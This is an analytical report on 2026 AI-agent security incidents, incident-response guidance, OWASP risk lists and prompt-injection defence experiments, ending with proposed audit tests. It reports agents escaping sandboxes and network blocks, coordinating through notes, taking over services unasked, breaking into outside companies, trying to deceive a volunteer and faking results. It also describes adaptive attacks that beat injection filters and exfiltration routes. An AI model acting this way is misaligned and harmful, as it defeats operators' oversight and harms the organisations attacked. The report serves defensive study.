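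Containing an agent takes more than one barrier, because any single barrier can fail. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run behind two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. Suppose an agent can get past each layer once in 100 attempts. If the layers are fully independent, it gets past both once in 10,000. If both rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service lets the agent through both, and the second layer adds almost no protection. The company therefore has to list the services that sandboxed agents can still reach and protect each one as part of the boundary.

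Narrower permissions help less against an agent that can compromise the system that issues them. OpenAI's agents started with a credential meant only for reading packages and ended up with administrator control. Fixing vulnerabilities quickly, raising alerts about attempted escapes and being able to stop the agent quickly matter more in that situation.

An authority failure calls for giving agents less access from the start. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, but open internet access also let them publish code and send messages. A second sandbox wall would not have prevented this, because the agents were using access they had been given. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked some of it, and a proxy that allowed only downloads could have stopped agents from publishing to code-hosting sites.

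Anthropic's case needs a different remedy from the others, because the boundary the company intended was not in place. A stronger barrier specified in the design documents would also have been missing in practice. The simplest useful control was a connection test before each series of runs.

These distinctions concern the operators' controls, but agents in both laboratories' cases also got past the victims' defences. They broke into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws, and into the organisations Anthropic's models reached through weaknesses as basic as poor passwords. A company therefore has reason to check its own public systems against these cases, even if it runs no agents.

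Ordinary office agents are more likely to have too much access than to break out of a sandbox, because companies deliberately connect them to mail and payment systems. The invoice agent that renews a subscription doesn't need to bypass any controls. Bhushan recommends a chain of credentials, each narrower than the last, like the one behind Maya's payment, with a record of who delegated what. He works in this area, so he has some interest in recommending it. The approach fits the renewal well, but it would not have contained OpenAI's agents.

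### Seven incidents and five controls

The table below compares these three cases with the company incidents described earlier. "Absent" means the operator did not have the control in the relevant place, whether by mistake or by choice. "Failed" means the operator had the control, but it neither prevented the harm nor led to a timely response. "Held" means the control worked, even if late. The marks cover the operator of the agent or integration and, for Salesloft Drift, its customers as well.

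| Incident | Identity | Connectors | Outbound limits | Telemetry | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Absent: many agents shared a credential until July | Failed: the package service became a way out | Failed: agents got around the network block | Failed: alerts did not lead to a timely stop | Failed: came a week after the attack |
| Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | Absent: internet open by mistake | Failed: nobody read the records for at least 12 weeks | Not reported for the six runs |
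| AISI | Not reported | Not reported | Absent: internet open by choice | Held: alert after about three days | Held: all runs ended within an hour of the alert |
| Salesloft Drift | Failed: stolen tokens worked, though not at Okta | Absent: affected connections allowed bulk exports | Not reported | Not reported | Held: tokens revoked 12 days after the exports began |
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Not reported | Failed: an outsider's email could draw on private data | Failed: data could leave | Not reported | Not reported |
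| Replit | Not reported | Absent: the agent could change the live database | Absent: the freeze was apparently only an instruction | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medicare portal | Not reported | Not reported | Absent: the agent could reach the portal | Failed: up to 54 days before the security team documented the breach | Not reported |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Telemetry at OpenAI is marked as failed because companies buy monitoring in order to act on it, but it could be marked as held, since the alerts were accurate and the records let investigators reconstruct the attack. Marking token revocation as held in the Drift case is generous, because it cut off access to data but did not stop a running agent.

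Outbound limits were absent or failed in six of the seven incidents. They were absent in four, and in three of those a basic measure would probably have helped: a connection test at Anthropic, download-only access at AISI, and a separate database at Replit. A company can reasonably start by finding out what its agents can reach and change.

Five of the seven accounts give no information about agents' identities, and the other two suggest modest benefits from separate identities. Separate credentials would have made OpenAI's agents easier to tell apart, but would not have fixed the flaws they exploited. Drift already had its own tokens, but these did not prevent the thefts.

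Telemetry failed in three cases, although each organisation had the records it needed. Anthropic had complete transcripts but did not search them until another company's disclosure prompted it to, so more logging would not have helped.

### Why the table can't rank the controls

The table cannot show how many incidents each control prevented, because it includes only cases where something went wrong or a researcher showed that it could. If a network limit blocks 999 attempts to send data out and misses one, the missed attempt may become a public incident, and the table would then list the control as "failed". The 999 blocked attempts would not be published. Nearly half of the table's 35 cells are also marked "not reported".

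The laboratory incidents happened under unusual conditions. The operators instructed the agents to hack something, gave some of them impossible tasks, and ran them without safeguards that customers normally have. The main model in OpenAI's case was an experimental one that the company had trained for persistence and never meant to release. OpenAI's agents also had far more time to reason on some tasks than its commercial products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. These conditions make similar behaviour less likely in an agent that handles invoices, but any company can still misconfigure a network or dismiss an alert, as the operators did.

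The organisations also controlled what they disclosed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly longer official review period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the agents' behaviour in May, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

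The investigators disclosed these limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about the text, though they stand by its conclusions. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They know of no important finding that OpenAI removed without this being disclosed in the report. Of the laboratory cases here, this one still came closest to being independently checked.

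Other incidents have probably gone unnoticed. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it reached had not detected the break-ins. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic and AISI planned reviews by METR.

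### The October guidance

On 16 October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. National Law Review groups the practices as follows:

| Phase | Practices | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Use single-use infrastructure, route permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, hold drills, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
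| Detect | 3–4 | Define each agent's boundary, monitor several layers, keep agents away from the monitors, and set traps that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence, including refused tool calls, shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from known good copies and verify containment before restarting |
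| Report | 8–10 | Notify affected organisations, report to government, and share information with the public |

Under the guidance, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is a sensible change of assumption after the summer's incidents. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved.

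Several practices directly address these failures. With single-use infrastructure, each run gets its own copy of a service, which the operator deletes afterwards. If each run had used a separate package service, OpenAI's agents would have had no obvious place to leave notes for one another. Operators should also test their controls before using them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A test of the network limit would have revealed Anthropic's open connection.

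The recovery practice would have helped OpenAI less. Under it, operators check that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's repair might have passed such a test on 7 July because it blocked the route the agents had used in June, but the agents then found another. A replay only shows whether a known gap is closed, so operators also need people or software to attack their defences and find new gaps. The agencies recommend this too, and sensibly warn operators to use AI for it only where an action outside the AI's scope could not harm critical systems.

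The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This category could encourage staff to report early signs like the agents' first notes in May. By 27 June, OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service without being told to, which seems to meet the definition of a control incident. A laboratory using these definitions would probably have found it harder to delay responding to the alert.

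Anthropic's case is harder to classify. A control incident must involve significant actions that nobody instructed. Anthropic told its models to break into a system and set no limits on where they could search, but it never meant them to attack real companies, so one operator could record the event as an instructed action and another could record it as a control incident. If insurers or customers start to ask how many incidents a laboratory has had, the answer will depend partly on how the laboratory interprets its own prompts.

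NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, with one part on cyber incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The organisations on the receiving end

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the guidance for leaving out identities and tokens, also argues that it neglects the victims. The guidance is written for the laboratory whose agent misbehaves, but a company the agent attacks has different work to do, such as finding out which accounts the agent used and what it copied.

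His criticism is partly right. The agencies do ask operators to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those used only to reach another target. They also ask operators to give those organisations' responders timelines and transcripts. These practices would have covered the cloud customer whose application OpenAI's agents used as a base during the attack on Hugging Face. But they are voluntary, and National Law Review's account mentions no deadline for the notice.

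The cases show why a deadline for notifying victims would matter. Within four days of starting its review, Anthropic had told the organisations it could reach, while OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare at least 29 days after documenting that breach. A victim that doesn't know about an intrusion won't know to replace stolen credentials, so the agent, or anyone who finds what it left behind, can keep using them.

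Sharing technical details helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials it had found in its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, and its investigators had seen the same outside account that OpenAI's team had traced. The two companies compared these details and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack, which they could not have done from a notice that announced only "unauthorised access".

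ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's May workshop on AI incidents identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Such terms would help a company that buys an agent or a connector, but they would do little for the open-source volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, or for the company that Opus 4.7 attacked because its name matched a fictional company's. Neither had agreed to take part in a test, so neither had a contract that let them demand a prompt warning.

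## Is there evidence that following a checklist reduces harm?

The 2026 incidents show how particular controls failed, but not whether companies that follow a checklist suffer less harm than companies that don't. Testing that requires counting what goes wrong with agents that have the controls and with similar agents that lack them. The guides from the six agencies and OpenAI contain no such comparison.

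The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate each of their five risk categories with one hypothetical scenario. These scenarios can't show whether the recommended practices would have prevented the harm.

The agencies consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" with current tests, so they ask researchers to develop better evaluations and use the results to "validate emerging security practices". Most of the list therefore rests on reasoning and experience with other software. Issuing the advice before validating it is defensible, because a company connecting an agent to its mailboxes this month needs advice now, and many of the practices are long established in ordinary security.

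OpenAI names no incident and reports no test in its guide, although it published the guide in the same month as its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Its invoice agent and coding agent are both hypothetical. In the coding example, a developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI says the repository's own rules should block both changes, and the agent should be able to propose a fix but not merge it.

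This reasoning is sound if the rules work, but OpenAI leaves each company to test whether they do. It lists eight kinds of attack or failure and what to check for each. For stolen or excessive authority, for example, the check is whether revocation works as intended. A company that runs these checks will learn more about its own agents than it could from anyone else's results, but other companies can learn from its results only if it publishes them.

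### The cases behind OWASP's list for agents

OWASP relied more on real events. In a post announcing its list for agents, it presents the ten entries as a response to incidents and names a case for six of them.

| Entry | Case that OWASP names |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
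| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| Rogue agents | Replit |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Insecure communication between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
| Exploitation of human trust | None |

In *Agentic Security*, a January presentation, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives examples for the other four entries. For one of them, he describes a false alarm that spreads through a chain of defensive agents until they shut down the network they protect. He names no organisation where this happened, and his examples for the other three entries also appear to be hypothetical. OWASP's claim that "these are not theoretical risks" is therefore better supported for some entries than for others.

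The six named cases also differ in how much harm they are known to have caused. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers with no known victims, whereas Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data. Retellings can also get details wrong. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the deleted database as Replit's own, but it belonged to the customer.

A real incident is a good reason to list a risk, but it doesn't show that the recommended remedy works. Suppose an agent with no limit on its email recipients leaks a customer file. A limit might have prevented the leak, or the agent might have leaked the file through a web address instead. OWASP promises "actionable mitigations" in its post but reports no test of them there.

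### A vote weighed against 6,639 incidents

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its older list, which covers all applications built on language models, not just agents. For the first time, the project used incident data to help set the ranking. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method in an article based partly on comments from Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair.

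The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built programs to sort them by type of risk, and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to the records. The project's leaders did not want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of specialists, but they considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the records differed widely.

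A simple weighted average shows how much the ranking favours the vote, although OWASP's exact scoring may differ. Suppose each risk gets two scores out of 100, with the vote weighted at 75% and the incidents at 25%. A risk that scores 100 in the vote and 0 on incidents gets 75. A risk that scores 70 in the vote and 85 on incidents gets 73.75, so it ranks lower despite a long record of harm.

Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten LLM risks, but it would have fallen outside the list on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams "fight injection hard", so few clean examples reach a public database.

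Good defences may explain the low count of prompt injection incidents, but there are other possible causes. Attackers may rarely use prompt injection because stolen passwords are easier. Victims may not notice it, or may not publish what they find. Someone may also classify an incident by its result, such as a data leak, when hidden text was the cause. OWASP could tell these explanations apart if it knew whether companies with strong defences had fewer incidents. Without that information, any count would fit the ranking, because a high count could be attributed to serious risk and a low one to good defences.

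Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the project's September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He concludes that companies now know where to start. The agreement is a fair reason to pay attention to permissions, but it doesn't show whether the recommended remedies work.

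According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's leaders wrote that they can now support their central advice with evidence. The advice is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Thousands of incidents can support the assumption, but to show that the design reduces harm, OWASP would also need to know which of the affected systems were designed this way and whether they suffered less harm. ReversingLabs mentions no such comparison and gives no error rate for the classifiers.

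Some practitioners doubt the advice itself. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that the industry will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He thinks this won't work because an agent's behaviour is new in every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection is strong against one-off reviews of an agent's behaviour but weaker against a payment cap, which works the same way however the agent behaves. He also cites no comparison between companies that follow a checklist and companies that don't.

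### Experiments on agent defences

Controlled experiments are better evidence than incident records because researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a defence, which makes any difference in results much easier to attribute to the defence. The experiments discussed here concern prompt injection. In a typical test, researchers give the agent a harmless task in a simulated mailbox, bank or chat system and hide a malicious instruction in something the agent will read.

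*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that tries to establish what caused each tool call, defines the two usual measures. The attack success rate is the percentage of attacks in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Utility under attack is the percentage of the user's own tasks that the agent completes while the attacks are present. Both are necessary because an agent that refuses to do anything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

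The defences fall into three groups:

- Prompt-level defences change the text the model reads, for example by marking outside content as data or by repeating the user's request after it.
- Filters use a separate classifier to detect injected instructions and block them.
- System-level designs restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model has read.

Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions. This is closer to the first two groups because it also relies on a model treating malicious text correctly.

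Filters have often done very well in tests with a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can reword the attack and try again. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences from the three groups with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using the model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against all of these except Progent, a system-level design.

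Progent checks each tool call against a policy that defines what the agent may do for its current task. The check runs outside the agent's model, so even if a hidden instruction manipulates the model, the resulting tool calls must still comply with the policy. However, a language model helps update the policy, and an attacker could target that model.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this weakness with a handwritten adaptive attack. Without Progent, standard attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated version of the chat service Slack, 19% in a banking application and never in an office workspace. With Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average across the three, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The test used only one adaptive attack and three runs, and a more inventive attacker might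 have done better. But the results agree with *AutoDojo*'s, and with the range of about 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's own developers reported.

With Progent's protection, the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks under attack. The rate fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to language models. A task that normally takes ten calls of two seconds each would take five minutes instead of 20 seconds.

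The workspace result gives the least support to a checklist that requires the same restriction on every agent. No attack had succeeded there without Progent, so adding it cut the agent's useful output by about half with no measurable gain in protection. In Slack, a company might accept a similar loss, because more than half the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent.

These experiments give more support to checklist items that limit an agent's tools and permissions than to items that rely on detecting malicious text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend injection filters, but say only that controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" common risks, which is consistent with the test results.

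### From a test result to a company's losses

A lower attack success rate doesn't tell a company how much less money it will lose. Its expected loss from prompt injection is roughly:

number of attacks × share that succeed × average loss from each success

The experiments measure only how often attacks succeed, but a company's losses also depend on how much each successful attack costs. Suppose a company's agent faces 100 attacks a year, 58% of them succeed, as with the undefended agent in Slack, and each success costs $2,000. The expected loss is $116,000 a year. A defence that cuts the success rate to 10.8%, as Progent did for standard attacks in Slack, reduces this to $21,600. Leaving the agent undefended but capping the loss from each successful attack at $200 reduces it to at most $11,600.

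If the undefended agent faces only one attack a year, its expected annual loss is $1,160, and the company may reasonably decide that the defense is not worth halving the agent's output. None of these experiments estimates how many attacks an ordinary office agent faces.

The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the test of Progent used a relatively weak model that anyone can download. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any automated review. Adding a defence to such a model could help much less than it did in these experiments, although a determined attacker may find wording that the testers did not.

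The tests also leave out some ordinary work. *AttriGuard* excluded 62 of its 944 combinations of task and attack, partly because in some of them the user had explicitly told the agent to act on untrusted content. Excluding those cases makes the measurements cleaner, since even a person would struggle to tell the task from the attack. But companies do give agents such work, as when an employee tells an agent to "do what the supplier asks in this email" and so lets the supplier decide part of what the agent does.

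These experiments don't test most of the checklists' other requirements. An attack success rate can't show whether giving each agent a separate identity shortens an investigation, or whether a tested emergency stop reduces losses. The experiments also don't cover an agent that renews a subscription with no attacker involved.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI companies, told NIST in March that the field is still "nascent" and that the security of agents is hard to evaluate. It asked for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection and for adversarial tests in highly realistic production environments. Its members sell many of the models used in these agents, so they would have little to gain from exaggerating how immature the testing is.

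### Surveys by companies that sell security

Security vendors also publish surveys about agents, but these are weaker evidence than the experiments, and headlines about them can mislead. For instance, Okta's figure that 91% of organisations use autonomous agents measures adoption, not harm.

A survey that asks about harm has to define it. Suppose a seller of agent security software asks 500 security managers whether their company has had a "confirmed or suspected" agent incident in the past year, and 400 say yes. The seller could report a figure of 80%, but if 320 of those managers only suspected an incident, the confirmed figure is 16%. Managers may also disagree about what counts as an incident. One might include a payment that the system refused, while another might leave out an unwanted subscription renewal because the agent had permission to pay.

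The seller may have recruited the managers from its own customers or from people who signed up for a talk on agent security, and both groups probably worry about agents more than most managers do. A company with five agents counts the same as one with 5,000, so nobody can work out a rate per agent. The seller also benefits from a high number, which is a good reason to ask for the full questions and how it recruited the managers, though it doesn't prove the number is wrong.

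Even a careful survey of incidents would not show whether following a checklist reduces harm unless it also recorded each company's controls. If managers reported those controls, some would describe the written policy rather than what the systems enforce.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Researchers have had more time to collect evidence on ordinary computer security than on AI agents. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed scheme that certifies organisations against five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt security updates. People have evaluated such schemes by studying certified organisations and comparing insurance claims. Claims are useful evidence because the insurer has paid money on them and also knows how many customers made none.

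The comparison can still mislead, because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. Those that do may already have security staff, better backups and managers who take security seriously. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be even when the certificate itself does nothing. Companies with a security team have a 1% chance of a claim each year, and companies without one have a 6% chance, whether or not they hold a certificate.

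| | 1,000 certified companies | 1,000 uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Have a security team | 900 | 200 |
| Have no security team | 100 | 800 |
| Claims from companies with a team | 9 | 2 |
| Claims from companies without a team | 6 | 48 |
| Total claims | 15 | 50 |

The certified companies make 70% fewer claims, but buying the certificate without changing anything else would not protect a company.

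An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same size, industry and security budget. Some differences will remain, such as how seriously a chief executive takes security, which no insurer records. The bias can also make a scheme look worse than it is. A company may seek a certificate because it has just been attacked, and its old weaknesses may then lead to another claim.

Insurance claims also miss some harm. A company won't claim for a loss smaller than its deductible, and it can't claim for a theft it hasn't noticed. Many agent errors, such as a $600 renewal that a manager would have refused, would be too small or too ambiguous to appear in claims.

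Evidence for conventional security controls applies to part of an agent checklist. Stealing an agent's token is much like stealing any other credential, so controls that limit one should help with the other. The evidence applies poorly to a confused deputy (an agent tricked into misusing its access) or an agent that exceeds its task. For example, an invoice agent with fully updated software and a correctly configured firewall can still pay a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in a PDF as white text.

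### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would compare agents that do similar work, use similar models and have access to similar data, but differ in their controls. For each one, the researchers would need at least these records:

| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work and access | Pays supplier invoices; can read the purchasing database | To compare similar agents |
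| Controls, confirmed by a test | Payment system refused a test transfer above the cap | To exclude controls that exist only on paper |
| Amount of activity | 400,000 tool calls in the year | To calculate a rate |
| Incidents, under one definition | Two payments outside the task | To count the same events everywhere |
| Loss and time to discovery | $3,100, found after four days | To measure harm as well as frequency |

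Incident counts mean little unless they are divided by the amount of agent activity. A company with 12 incidents in 4 million tool calls has three per million, while a company with four incidents in 200,000 calls has 20 per million. The second company's incident rate is almost seven times as high, even though it reports fewer incidents.

Detection is a harder problem because one of the controls under study, telemetry, changes how many incidents a company notices. Suppose a checklist cuts the true number of incidents from 20 to 10 but raises the share that the company notices from 30% to 90%. The company would report six incidents without the checklist and nine with it, so the checklist would appear to have made things worse. The researchers therefore need to look for incidents in the same way in both groups, for example by having outside investigators search the receiving systems' logs.

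Assigning a security control at random would keep differences between careful and careless companies from biasing the comparison. A provider that runs agents for thousands of customers could turn on a new outbound limit for a random half of them in January and for the rest in April. This would give the provider two comparable groups for three months, and every customer would still get the limit. The provider could end the comparison early if one group did much worse.

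The number of customers a study needs depends on how rare the harm is. If 2% of customers would have a serious incident during the comparison, and the control halves that to 1%, the study needs about 2,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers instead count cases of minor overreach that affect 20% of customers, and the control halves those too, about 200 in each group would be enough. The smaller study is far more practical, but it helps only if controls that reduce minor overreach also reduce serious incidents.

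Testing a whole checklist at once would also leave companies unsure which items had helped, but testing every combination of just five controls would mean comparing 32 setups, too many for most studies. It would be more useful to start with the controls that cause the most lost work, such as restrictions as tight as Progent's, and to measure unfinished tasks as well as incidents. Studies also need to be quick, because developers replace their models within months and the results of a two-year study might apply only to agents that are no longer used.

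Neither the six agencies nor OpenAI cites a study of this kind in support of its recommendations. Riggs and colleagues found agreement among those who wrote to NIST, but that can't replace a study. Some of these respondents asked for things that would make such a study easier. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a request from Google for tests designed for agents, and one from Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network for a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Another group proposed sharing information through existing industry bodies.

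A shared database would help researchers count failures under one definition, but it would not record how many agents ran all year without a failure or what controls those agents had. Providers of agent platforms already hold much of that information in their customers' settings and activity logs. Because these providers have a commercial interest in the findings, they would need to let independent researchers analyse the data and publish unfavourable results.

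## Which requirements are too vague to check?

A requirement is checkable if two auditors who see the same evidence would agree on whether a company meets it. Researchers need this agreement to compare companies with and without a control, and auditors, insurers and customers need it too.

Auditors can already check some items in the guides. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell companies to deny access to any agent or key that is not in their registry. An auditor can present an unregistered key and see whether the system rejects it. The agencies also want agents to have "no write access to logs", which an auditor can test by trying to change a log entry with the agent's credential. Another auditor who repeats either test should get the same result.

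A company can test a checklist's wording by giving two auditors the same evidence and comparing their verdicts, but it should allow for chance agreement. If each auditor passes 80 of 100 items at random, they will still agree on about 68 (64 that both pass and 4 that both fail). Agreement on 70 items would therefore suggest that the wording hardly guides them.

Many items in the two guides would do badly in such a trial. They have four kinds of fault, which need different repairs.

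### Undefined terms

The agencies want a person to approve "high impact actions" before an agent carries them out, but auditors could disagree about which actions qualify. If the invoice agent changes the email address in a supplier's record, one auditor may consider this a clerical edit, while another may consider it high impact because it could send the company's payment queries to a fraudster. The agencies give examples of serious errors, including the deletion of "critical records", but "critical" also needs a definition.

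The agencies tell companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Once a company has written down its classification, auditors can apply it consistently. But two companies may classify the same action differently, so their results are hard to compare.

OpenAI wants companies to limit an agent's authority to "the task at hand". It explains how a token can represent a task, but not how broad a task may be. Auditors could agree that the invoice agent has a valid task token but disagree about whether its task included the subscription renewal. This would be easier to settle if every task had to list its permitted operations, records and spending limits, as Maya's task 881 does.

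OpenAI's advice to reassess "meaningful changes" is clearer because it lists the kinds of change that count. But the list doesn't include a new model, so if a provider replaces the model behind an agent, auditors may disagree about whether the agent needs a review.

### Missing thresholds

OpenAI asks for "short-lived" credentials without giving a maximum. A five-minute token and an eight-hour token could both qualify, although a thief could do far more with the second. The agencies are more precise and ask for credentials that "expire when the job is complete". This works for a single payment, but the job of an agent that watches a mailbox all year has no obvious end.

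The agencies also tell companies to "periodically" compare their registry with the agents actually running, and to interrupt "long-running tasks". A company that compares them once a year arguably complies, although it could take a year to find a forgotten agent.

Missing numbers are usually the easiest fault to repair, because a company can supply its own. For example, neither guide sets a time limit for an emergency stop. A company can set one by dividing the harm it will tolerate by the rate at which the agent could cause it. If the agent reads 20 customer records a minute, and the company will tolerate the exposure of 100 more after someone decides to stop it, all access must end within 5 minutes (100 ÷ 20).

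### Escape clauses

The agencies advise companies to isolate agents "where possible". Almost any isolation is possible if a company spends enough money or gives up enough convenience, so the phrase doesn't specify how much effort a company should make. OpenAI similarly asks for credentials that are "short-lived when possible".

OpenAI applies the qualification "where supported" to a method of identifying an agent's software. This is a better qualification because an auditor can check it by reading the product's documentation and trying the feature. A company can't claim an exception merely because the feature would take a month to set up.

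The word "possible" can also make a requirement unachievable. The agencies want privileges at the "narrowest possible level". If the complaints agent is allowed to read one customer's complaint, a strict auditor could ask why it can also read the customer's telephone number and, after the company hides the number, ask about the postcode. A more relaxed auditor would have approved the agent's original access.

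A company sometimes needs an exception, for example when an old accounting package can't accept short-lived credentials. It can make the exception checkable by recording who approved it and why, which other control reduces the risk, and when the exception ends. An auditor can then fail a company that has no record or has let the end date pass.

### Demands without an established method

Some requirements would remain hard to check even with better definitions and numbers. For example, the agencies want companies to detect "discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviours". Part of this is easy, because if the invoice agent reports that it paid a paper supplier $3,200, software can search the payment system's log for a payment with that payee and amount.

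An agent's intentions are harder to check. In the example of the stolen supplier list, the agent's log described the email as a payment query. Hidden instructions may have presented the theft to the agent as a payment query, in which case the log matched what the agent planned to do. An investigator can't confirm this by observing the agent's intention directly. The model's stated reasons are useful evidence, but they may leave out what influenced its choice.

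A company could test a detector by planting mismatches in old records. Suppose it mixes 50 altered records with 950 genuine ones, and the detector flags 40 of the altered records and 19 of the genuine ones. The detector found 80% of the altered records, and about a third of its 59 alerts were false. Two auditors could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether the detector would notice a real deception, because a person invented all the mismatches.

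The agencies' advice to score an agent's "reputation and trust" has the same problem. A supplier can give an agent a score of 87, but there is no common scale for judging it. Since the agencies themselves have doubts about validation, it would be fairer to treat such items as research goals. The company could require the comparison with payment logs now and run the intention detector as an experiment.

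### A test of connector scope

The three tests below replace vague items with a procedure, a pass mark and a list of evidence. The numbers are examples, and a company should adjust them to its own risks.

For the complaints agent, "narrowest possible level" could become "the agent can read only the complaint it is handling, and only until that task ends". The tester works in a copy of the customer database filled with invented customers:

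1. Open one complaint as a task and obtain the agent's ordinary credential for it.
2. Send requests straight to the connector, without going through the model. A cautious model might decline a forbidden request, which would hide a missing control.
3. Request the permitted complaint five times, with slightly different inputs.
4. Try to read 20 other customers' complaints, and try ten edits and ten exports.
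5. Close the task and try ten more times to read the original complaint.

The connector passes if it allows all five permitted requests and refuses all 50 forbidden ones. The test includes permitted requests because a broken connector that refuses everything would otherwise appear secure. Allowing even one forbidden request is a failure, because a fixed rule should block them all.

The tester keeps the requests, the database's log of what it accepted and refused, the approved tool list and the connector's version number. The company repeats the test every three months and whenever the connector or its permissions change.

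### A test of outbound limits

OpenAI wants controls on network traffic to prevent sensitive data "from reaching unapproved destinations". To test this, a company sets up a server that records everything it receives, at an address not on the agent's permitted list. The tester then tries to send the server an invented customer record by each route the agent has, including the command line, email, every connected tool, and links or images that load automatically in the agent's answers.

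The tester tries to send five versions of the record (plain, compressed, encoded, split into pieces and hidden in a web address) by each of six routes, making 30 attempts. The control passes if nothing reaches the server, the company's logs show all 30 refusals, and a harmless request to a permitted address still works. The evidence is the server's log, the company's logs, and the lists of permitted destinations and tested routes. The test's most likely weakness is an incomplete list of routes, so someone other than the agent's developer should check that list.

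Thirty refusals are good evidence that a fixed list of addresses works, because the list treats every request to the same address alike. They are weaker evidence for a filter that uses a model to recognise sensitive data, because it may catch one record and miss a similar one. If such a filter misses nothing in 30 independent attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The company would need about 300 attempts without a miss to lower that limit to 1%.

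A tutorial for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* gives an example of an outbound rule with a fixed verdict for each of three cases. The rule allows an ordinary internal email, removes a tracking token from another and blocks a message to an external address. Two auditors who run these cases should agree on the outcome. But the rule recognises tokens by the characters "TRACK-", so it would miss a token in another format, and a company that tests only the three listed cases would not discover this.

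### A test of the emergency stop

OpenAI wants security teams to be able to "stop unsafe work". Halting an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, so the test has to time both. The tester gives the invoice agent a long task in a test environment, with one job delegated to another agent and one payment waiting in a queue. A responder with no advance warning receives an alert, decides to stop the agent and starts the stop procedure. Timing starts at that decision, because a separate test should measure how long the company takes to notice a problem.

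| What the tester checks | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
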